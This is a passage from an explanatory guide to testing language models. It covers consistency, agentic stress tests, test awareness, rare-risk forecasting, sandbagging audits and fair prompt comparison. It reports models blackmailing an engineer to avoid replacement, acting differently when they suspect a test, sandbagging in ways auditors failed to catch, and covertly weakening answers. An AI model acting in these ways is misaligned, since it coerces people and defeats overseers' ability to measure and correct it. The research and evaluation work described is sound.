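| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Order of the options | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Average of all seven kinds of change | 84.9% | 78.7% |

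Opinion answers were less consistent than factual ones, and about two thirds of the gap came from the order of the options and the layout. The figures for option order look suspiciously low, because a model that knows a fact should pick it wherever it appears in the list. Kamal and colleagues describe converting changed labels back to the original options, but for reordered options they mention only tracking the correct answer, which an opinion question doesn't have. If they compared letters instead of the options' content, a model that kept its opinion would look inconsistent. Without option order, average consistency is 91% for factual questions and 86% for opinion questions, so a smaller gap remains.

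One likely reason is that opinion questions have no correct answer for training to reinforce, so a model more often gives different options similar probabilities. A single answer is therefore poor evidence that a model holds a view.

A model can answer consistently when given the same prompt and still answer differently in another language. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The answers were consistent enough for the researchers to identify a model from its responses, but switching language changed the profiles, and changed them differently for different models. The models also gave no valid answer to 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. Dropping those items would make the models seem more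 opinionated than they are.

Some of the views a model states change less with the prompt than others. In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, giving models a one-sentence role hardly changed whether they described the world as good or safe, but it changed many of their answers about morality and society. To be defensible, a claim about a model's view would need to list the wordings, option orders, languages and roles under which the answer stayed the same. When an employee asks the leave assistant whether the company's policy is fair, the answer may depend on all of these.

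### Blackmail in a simulated company

Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model will do when it has tools and a goal. In June 2025, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of stress tests in simulated companies. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running.

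In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes Anthropic's earlier description of the best-known scenario. Claude Opus 4 could read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. Anthropic later tested 16 models in total and found that models from other developers also had the problem.

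An obvious criticism is that the scenario forces the result by giving the model a threat and a damaging secret, as a thriller would, so the model continues the plot. This is a good reason not to treat the blackmail rate as a forecast for ordinary companies, where few inboxes contain both, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a model with access to email can choose blackmail under pressure.

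Anthropic's later experiments on whistleblowing help to separate the effects of the script from those of the setting. *Petri* (2025) describes how researchers placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine tasks such as summarising documents, hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files, and then varied the conditions.

| Condition | Effect on whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| The model works alone towards a goal that the wrongdoing threatens | Much more likely than when it reports to a user, whom it usually just tells |
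| Senior managers appear uninvolved | Less likely, and the model prefers to raise the matter internally |
| The files contain dramatic hints that regulators must not find out | A measurable increase only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 |
| The files say that the activity is harmless | Less common, but it still happens |

Some models tried to report the company even in a harmless case where it was dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic takes this as support for the idea that models are partly playing a role in a story, which lends some support to the criticism. But role-playing can't explain everything, because dramatic hints had no measurable effect on most of the models, while the degree of autonomy and the managers' involvement had substantial effects.

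Whistleblowing appeared when the simulated developers gave models powerful tools, wide access to information and explicit instructions to act independently. A company controls all three. If the leave assistant can send email only to HR, it can't write to a regulator or a newspaper, whatever its tendencies.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that newer models did better on most measures in its behavioural tests, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 giving the best results. The tests covered many kinds of behaviour and did not simply repeat the blackmail scenario, so they don't show how often current models would blackmail the engineer.

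### Testing one model with another

Building scenarios like these by hand takes a lot of work. Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, automates most of it. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation and the behaviour to look for. In one seed, client files at a wealth-management firm reveal that the firm's AI adviser will be instructed the next day to favour risky investments for every client. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the files and tool results, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

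The seed largely determines what Petri can find. In the whistleblowing tests, the auditor sometimes set up the model as an ordinary assistant and then asked whether any authorities ought to know. Those runs tested whether the model would follow a hint rather than whether it would act on its own initiative. Anthropic found that detailed seeds give more realistic results, because an auditor with a vague seed fills the gaps with implausible details.

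The mix of seeds also affects the average score. Suppose a model deceives the user in half of the scenarios that tempt it to. If 10 of 100 seeds contain such a temptation, the overall rate is 5%, and if 40 do, it is 20%. Anthropic therefore says that comparisons between models are informative but absolute scores rarely are.

Comparisons between models can also be misleading. In the first large test of 14 models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 often wrote tool requests in the wrong format. A model that can't use an email tool may look well behaved because it sends nothing. Judge models can also be biased. GPT-5 gave OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than other judges did, so Anthropic averaged the results from five auditors and five judges.

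Petri is meant for discovering behaviours. Anthropic built a second tool, Bloom, to measure how common a known behaviour is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any examples, and works out what to measure.
2. It writes scenarios that might produce the behaviour.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing both the user and the tools.
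4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. To check Bloom, the team used system prompts to give models ten unusual habits, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often. The team also scored 40 conversations by hand. The ranking from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs, which is good agreement, but the team had refined the judge's instructions partly on that model's mistakes.

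In Bloom, the seed is a configuration file that also records the models and settings for each stage. These choices can matter as much as the description of the behaviour. For one habit, the altered model scored about one point higher than the original when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, and about six points higher when other models did. The model that writes the scenarios also matters. For a test of political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the seed with every result.

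Scores varied most across repeats of a scenario when its average score was in the middle of the scale. Such scenarios are like questions where two answers are almost equally likely. An HR team testing whether the leave assistant reveals medical information might find that it always refuses a stranger and always answers the employee concerned. Its response could vary when a line manager has a plausible reason for asking, and a seed that mentions only strangers would not test this case.

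Settings can change behaviour as well as accuracy. Bloom showed that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less in decisions at higher reasoning effort, with the biggest drop between medium and high. It more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing the alternatives more evenly.

### When a model can recognise a test

These methods assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use, an assumption that is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured this at OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

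| What GPT-5.2 did | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled the transcript a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoned unprompted that it was in a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about how someone might be overseeing it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The first row is less alarming than it sounds, because the model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and recognising a mathematics exam need not change the answer. The model also had the full transcript and was asked directly whether it came from a test. The other two rows are more worrying because nobody had asked the model to consider whether it was being tested.

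*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. It scored models by the probability that they rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The four open models it tried scored 0.78 to 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5.

If a is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, then

measured rate = a × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

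Suppose the leave assistant treats 99% of test requests as tests and never reveals medical details in those cases, but reveals them in 5% of the relevant requests it treats as real. Among 1,000 test requests, it would treat only ten as real, and there is a 60% chance that it would reveal no medical details in any of them. The team would then see a perfect score, even though the assistant would reveal medical details in about 50 of every 1,000 such requests from employees that it treated as real.

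That example assumes a large change in behaviour, but the evidence for one is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers. It also cites a study in which changing the internal signs of test awareness shifted safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. Researchers have also trained a model to write certain notes in its code only during tests. This shows that a model can behave differently in tests, but not how often this arises by accident.

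A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often the Beam model says it is being tested during safety tests with how often it says so in real use. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. This is an encouraging sign that the tests look realistic, but the report warns that silence isn't evidence that the model is unaware.

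Testers can reduce test awareness by making scenarios more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seed instructions and added a model that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, these changes reduced voiced test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Misbehaviour stayed at broadly similar rates for most models, which suggests that the awareness they removed had not been suppressing much of it. But several models took less unprompted initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities now surrounded by ordinary material, so a realistic test can miss a behaviour.

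### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues test models on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take a conversation with an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts misbehaviour in the replies. GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness in these replays at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

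The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. For the kinds of misbehaviour that an older method also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older method 54%. The older method used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

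For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The rate predicted from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, such as how tools behaved.

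The HR team could use the same approach before changing the leave assistant's system prompt, by replaying last month's questions with the new prompt. It would need to protect employees' privacy and simulate the leave-booking tool so that the test doesn't book anyone's leave. Realistic simulation is possible but takes work. In OpenAI's tests on coding agents, a model tried to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, the code files, past tool results and read-only network access.

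### Rare behaviour at scale

Even a realistic test can be too small. The formula for pass@k also gives the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in k requests. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests:

| Requests | Expected cases | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

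A test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests, but a million requests will produce about ten cases. Even if a behaviour never appears in n tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean tests, that upper limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million requests.

How much this matters depends on how many requests the system handles. A leave assistant that answers 200 questions a day would show the behaviour about 0.7 times a year on average, while a provider handling a million requests a day would see it ten times a day on average. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

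In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate such risks from smaller samples. They estimate the probability that each request gets a bad reply, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many replies, whereas a test normally records only whether a reply was bad. Most requests carry almost no risk, so they base the forecast on the riskiest ones.

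They found that the highest probability of a bad reply rises with the number of requests, and that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of that probability by roughly the same factor. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the factor is two thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives −1.33 and −0.89, which predict a 4.6% chance for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

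Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a remote risk from a common one, but not to guarantee a particular rate. The method fits a line to only the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast.

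Researchers also tested their forecasting method on system prompts, which matters to developers who can't know what instructions their customers will write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers measured how likely each prompt made the model to choose the worse of two actions, such as avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability, based on a small sample of prompts, were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample made the worse action the more likely choice. The test used multiple-choice questions, so the model might behave differently with real tools.

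All these forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, but that assumption can be fragile. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only 500 samples to estimate the chance of a harmful reply when it is around one in 10,000. But ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change that chance by several orders of magnitude. Two small models also swapped places in a safety ranking once each request had 1,000 tries. A team therefore learns little about the risk of a sensitive request by testing one wording once.

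*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model produces runaway output, which can be expensive. The method needs only the model's replies, so a company could use it on a model it rents. It finds the prompts that produce the longest replies, explores similar prompts, and repeats with a higher length threshold. If one prompt in ten passes each threshold, five rounds reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. Some estimates took as few as 200 runs.

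However, the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the probabilities changed considerably when the researchers generated the prompts differently. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in real use. An HR team worried about runaway replies can cap their length. Removing the assistant's access to medical records would protect employees from a rare disclosure better than any estimate of how often one might happen.

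## Testing whether a model can do more than it shows

Suppose the leave assistant works out 45 of 100 shared-leave entitlements correctly. The model may still be able to do the calculation, because inability is only one of several possible causes of that score. Another is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test because of its training, its instructions or its own strategy.

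| Possible cause | What the company could observe |
|---|---|
| Poor prompt | A clearer instruction or a solved example raises the score |
| Missing tool or document | The log shows no look-up, and answers improve when someone supplies the data |
| Too little effort | A higher effort setting raises the score |
| Refusal | The model declines in words, and may answer a more innocent phrasing |
| Safeguard that passes the request to a weaker model | The provider's usage record names another model |
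| Sandbagging | Possibly nothing |
| Lack of ability | Nothing the company tries raises the score |

Sandbagging can look the same as a lack of ability. A low score can also have several causes at once, so a change that doesn't help on its own may still be necessary. Higher effort won't raise the score while the assistant can't look up start dates, but it may once the company adds a tool for this.

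### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with automated checks on every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the checks blocked requests about hacking techniques and biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. If a company had switched on fallback, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Otherwise the company received a refusal, usually with a code identifying the subject.

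A company that reads only the answers could miss the switch to Opus 4.8. The API marks the point where Opus 4.8 takes over, but later turns in the same conversation can go straight to it with no marker. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, which lists the models used for each reply.

The checks also cover text that the user didn't write. A file or search result in the context can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The early checks were so strict that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though it soon stopped doing so. A medical certificate in the leave assistant's context might also have triggered the switch.

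These switches make scores hard to interpret. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports two results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 retried the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards therefore blocked at least 37% of the questions. Neither score shows the extent of Fable 5’s scientific knowledge, because the higher one includes answers from Opus 4.8 and the lower one partly measures how often the safeguards blocked questions.

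On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted. The diverted tasks may also have been harder.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. A company could not have seen this restriction in any log. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. About a day after launch, following heavy criticism, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible. An HR assistant would hardly have been affected, but a company testing Fable 5 on AI engineering could have mistaken the weakened answers for the model's best.

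### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers rarely know a model's true ability, so they can't tell how much of it an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a model on examples that showed a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer when it didn't. The trained model then did well with the password and badly without it.

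Researchers can try to bring out the hidden ability without the password and compare the result with the known ceiling:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a method that raises its score without the password to 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

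Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. In 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise.

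The quality of the examples mattered too. When they came from a weak model, Llama 7B, the locked model often remained far below its full ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task, a grader marks the attempts, and training favours the successful ones. This recovered most of the model's programming ability. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating one so weak at the subject that it produced few correct solutions to reward.

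Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The number of training examples helps to distinguish these cases. One example can hardly teach a model to program, but several hundred might teach it the conventions of a narrow task.

### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter and colleagues used this approach to compare prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. Activation steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs, to change its output in a particular way.

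They tested two kinds of model with hidden abilities: an ordinary password-locked model and a "circuit-broken" model designed to resist elicitation better. They made the second by training a password-locked model further, so that its internal state, as well as its output, differs when the password is missing.

Prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's ability. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer takes a single token, so a prompt has to influence the model only once, while a program takes many tokens and the model can fall back into bad answers at any of them. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

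In November 2026, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested more methods on the same two kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used both raw Mistral models and versions trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy (%) rather than the share recovered. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%.

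| Method | Password-locked, raw | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, raw | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

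In *The Elicitation Game*, the raw circuit-broken model scored close to guessing when given only solved examples, so a tester who tried nothing else might have concluded that it knew nothing. Writing the start of the model's answer for it raised the score to 60.8%. Neither method helped the instruction-tuned version much, so prompting doesn't work well on every circuit-broken model.

Ordinary fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the recommendation to use it. The number of examples may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues used only four examples in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

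The last row of the table shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. They compared how the heads' activity varied together when the model tried to answer correctly and when it held back, then trained only the heads whose links had weakened most. The method had the best result on the hardest of the four models, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

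They also told four ordinary models to underperform on MMLU. Five solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral 24B's from 24% to 16%. The examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's score only from 16.5% to 20%, while a light form of fine-tuning raised it to 74%. The result a team gets from a single method therefore depends heavily on the model.

A score well below the guessing rate suggests that a model can recognise enough right answers to avoid them, provided that the grader isn't rejecting correct answers for their format. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer right.

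### An audit with unknown sandbaggers

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested the harder case, where the investigators don't know which models are hiding something, in Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. To cause false alarms, it also gave some of the models harmless but odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

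The second team could question the models and examine their internal states, but not train them. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit for deployment. Cedar was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that the first team had trained to imitate a real 8-billion-parameter model, so its mistakes looked natural.

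The auditors then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger, but withdrew the same correct verdict on Oak because they had no time to train it on the task where it held back. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. However, it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so it was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A company that only wants a working assistant has little need to know whether fine-tuning removed sandbagging or improved an honest model, but a safety institute may need to know whether the model, or its developer, was hiding something.

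The model Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that used tools, and only when the list of tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed as well as it could. Ordinary models can also do better after a trivial change of layout, so a jump in the score doesn't show whether someone hid the ability.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. Both sandbagging models also came from the same original model, and one team of auditors is too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go undetected.

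### When a test supports an upper bound

A safety evaluator may want to go further and conclude that a model won't exceed a certain score in use. The argument for such an upper bound begins with fine-tuning the model to do its best on one set of tasks and then measuring it on another. It needs four premises:

1. If the model holds back on the test tasks, it also holds back on some of the training tasks.
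2. The training rewards the model's best work.
3. The training removes the tendency to hold back.
4. Nobody who uses the model later will have better methods than the testers.

The first premise can fail if a model holds back on very few tasks. If it holds back on one of ten tasks, and the evaluators randomly put five in the training set and five in the test set, there is a 50% chance that the model is never trained on the task where it holds back. Experiments suggest that this matters. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, but that training on a subject where the model hadn't been holding back was much less effective. Taylor and colleagues also failed to unlock their sandbagging models by training them on tasks where they performed normally.

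The second premise becomes harder to defend as models improve. If the examples come from people or weaker models, training may teach the model to imitate their limits, as happened with the examples from Llama 7B. A model may also work best in ways that no person would demonstrate. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it can reward only what the model tries, so if the model never tries its best strategy during training, that strategy would stay hidden.

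The third premise has good support for deliberately locked models, since one example was often enough. But in a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards. A model that learned to hold back in some other way might need even more.

The fourth premise holds only temporarily. A new harness or tool can raise a model's score without any change to its parameters, so an upper bound on its performance needs a date for retesting.

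Some evaluators may prefer to argue that the model probably isn't sandbagging. They can check that its score fits the trend from earlier models, and that it mostly gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong. These checks would catch crude sandbagging, but Cedar learned, through deliberate training, to copy a weaker model's natural pattern of mistakes. A model that sandbagged without such training might be less able to imitate a weaker one so closely. The evaluators would also have to rule out that the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.

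### The UK institute's protocol

Under the AI Security Institute's protocol, researchers run elicitation as an ordinary experiment. Before the main test, they set a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a small pilot. They keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the setup, and allow for differences between the development and test tasks. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both failed and successful attempts in a standard format so that colleagues don't repeat work.

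The HR team could do the same on a small scale. Its baseline is the current score of 45%. In a pilot with ten separate questions, the team might find that the assistant never looks up the employee's start date. The team would fix this, try a few other changes, and measure the best version on questions it hadn't used before. It would also record changes that made no difference, such as higher effort.

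The institute also adjusts the experiment to the skills and resources of the people it is worried about. For the HR team, this would mean testing for both an employee who types one hurried question and one who spends an afternoon trying to talk the assistant into extra leave.

In its 2024 guidelines, METR recommended basic fine-tuning, suitable tools and the best available harness, but called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Experiments with locked models have since supported the advice to fine-tune. Guidance for outside evaluators from the international network NAAIMES (2026) now lists elicitation experiments as a step in running an evaluation.

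### What a company can do through an API

A company that rents a model through an API can use only some of these methods.

| Method | Available through an API? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, solved examples, documents, tools, effort settings, repeated tries | Usually |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | Depends on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the provider offers it for that model |
| Steering, training selected attention heads, reading internal states | No |

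Even the fine-tuning in the second row can be unavailable. Bricken and colleagues note that Anthropic normally doesn't allow it with Claude Opus 4.8. A company using that model can therefore try the methods that often work on multiple-choice questions, but may not be able to use fine-tuning, the only method that worked on the circuit-broken model's programming.

The company can learn more from success than from failure. If one version of the leave assistant gets 80 of 100 new shared-leave questions right, and the answers haven't leaked into the prompt, the model can clearly answer most questions of this kind. If every version stays near 45, the company knows only that its own methods don't get better results from this model. That is enough reason to send shared-leave questions to HR or try another model, but the company can't conclude that the model lacks the ability, or that it isn't sandbagging.

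Sandbagging is still an unlikely explanation for a poor score on leave calculations. Researchers had trained or told the sandbagging models in these studies to underperform. Niyigaba and colleagues cite work in which models underperformed without being told to, but only in controlled experiments. A missing document or a badly described tool is much more common and easier to check for.

The company should be more careful when it hopes the model can't do something. Even if testers never get the assistant to book more leave than the policy allows, a more patient employee might find a prompt that works. The booking system itself should therefore enforce the limit.

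## Designing a test that accounts for prompting

Suppose the company wants to replace the leave assistant's model and is choosing between two others, A and B. B costs £10,000 a year more. The assistant answers about 50,000 questions a year, and each wrong answer costs £5 in staff time to correct. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth £2,500 a year, and B has to be four points more accurate to cover its extra cost. The team needs this figure before it designs the test, because a test that can only detect a gap of nine points can't show whether B is four points better.

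The four-point threshold applies to the models' typical results. If the assistant will book leave unsupervised, the team should compare the models' floors instead. If the worry is an employee who argues for extra leave, it should compare the models' ceilings. The team should write down which measure will decide the choice before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever one favours the model it already likes.

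### Choosing the questions

The best test questions come from a random sample of what employees have asked. Public rankings are a poor substitute. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that no combination of model and harness did best on every kind of task.

A test may need to include more rare but difficult questions than their share of real use, and the team then has to weight the results by how often each type of question really occurs. Suppose questions about shared leave make up 5% of real questions but 50 of the 200 test questions. If a model gets 45% of those right and 90% of the rest, its raw score is 79%. Its expected score in use is 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × 90, or 88%.

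The sample also has to resemble future questions. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, coding agents used flight data from 2005 and 2006 to improve a program that predicts delays. On flights from 2007, the gain was only a third as large. Similarly, a sample of questions from March could miss a policy change in April.

Many questions will be easy for both models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that they no longer separated the leading models well. Easy questions don't help separate A from B either, but the team should keep them, because dropping them would make the difference look larger than employees will find it in use.

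### Which prompts are fair?

Evaluators disagree about whether two models should get the same prompt. A shared prompt keeps the conditions equal, but it may suit one model better than the other. Tuning a prompt for each model avoids that, but the result depends partly on the skill of whoever did the tuning. A third option is to test each model in the setup the company plans to use.

| Prompts | Question answered | Main weakness |
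|---|---|---|
| Several shared prompts | Which model does better with ordinary, untuned prompts? | Neither model may be at its best |
| Best prompt for each model | Which model could do better after equal work on both? | Depends on the time and skill spent on tuning |
| The company's planned setup | Which model works better in this product now? | May change with the next edit to the prompt |

The three can give different winners without any of them being wrong. Suppose the results are as follows.

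| Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt, written for A | 82% | 79% |
| Average of five shared prompts | 79% | 80% |
| Best prompt for each, after equal tuning | 84% | 89% |

A company that wants to switch tomorrow without rewriting anything should keep A. If it can spend two weeks on the prompt, B leads by five points, which is above the threshold.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), separates how models produce answers from how evaluators grade them. Grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has to find a prompt that works for it.

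Zhang and colleagues address the same dispute for harnesses. They accept comparisons that run every model in one fixed harness, or every model in every harness. One objection is that companies deploy a model and a harness together, so separating them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment, but argue that a ranking of models has to isolate the model's contribution. The HR team is choosing a product, so it can mostly treat the model and harness as one unit, but the developer of a public leaderboard has to separate them.

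They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200, so the count makes rankings look less stable than the evidence warrants.

If the team tunes a prompt for each model, it should give each one the same number of trial prompts and the same tuning questions. It also needs new questions for the final comparison, because the best of twenty equally good prompts can look several points better on the tuning questions than it is. NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration, then using 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 200 questions, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the final test, too few to separate similar models. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute numbers matter more. A team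 that tries only a few prompts can use most of its questions for the final test.

### How many questions, prompts and runs

A measured score differs from the true one for several reasons. If a team runs P prompts on the same N questions, R times each, the variance of the average score is

Vp/P + Vi/N + Vip/(NP) + Vr/(NPR)

The square root of this variance is the standard error. The values below are illustrative.

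| Term | What varies | Value | As a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vp | Some prompts raise or lower the whole score | 0.0009 | 3 points |
| Vi | Some questions are harder than others | 0.1225 | 35 points |
| Vip | A prompt helps on some questions and hurts on others | 0.03 | 17 points |
| Vr | The same prompt and question give different results on different runs | 0.05 | 22 points |

Averaging over independent draws divides the variance by the number of draws. Using five prompts therefore cuts the contribution of Vp to a fifth, but leaves Vi/N unchanged because all five use the same questions. Each new combination of question and prompt reduces the contribution of Vip, and each additional answer reduces that of Vr.

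With one prompt, 1,000 questions and one run, the variance is

0.0009 + 0.0001225 + 0.00003 + 0.00005 = 0.0011025

and the standard error is 3.3 points. With five prompts on 200 questions, it is

0.00018 + 0.0006125 + 0.00003 + 0.00005 = 0.0008725

and the standard error falls to 3.0 points for the same number of calls to the model.

| Prompts | Questions | Runs | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
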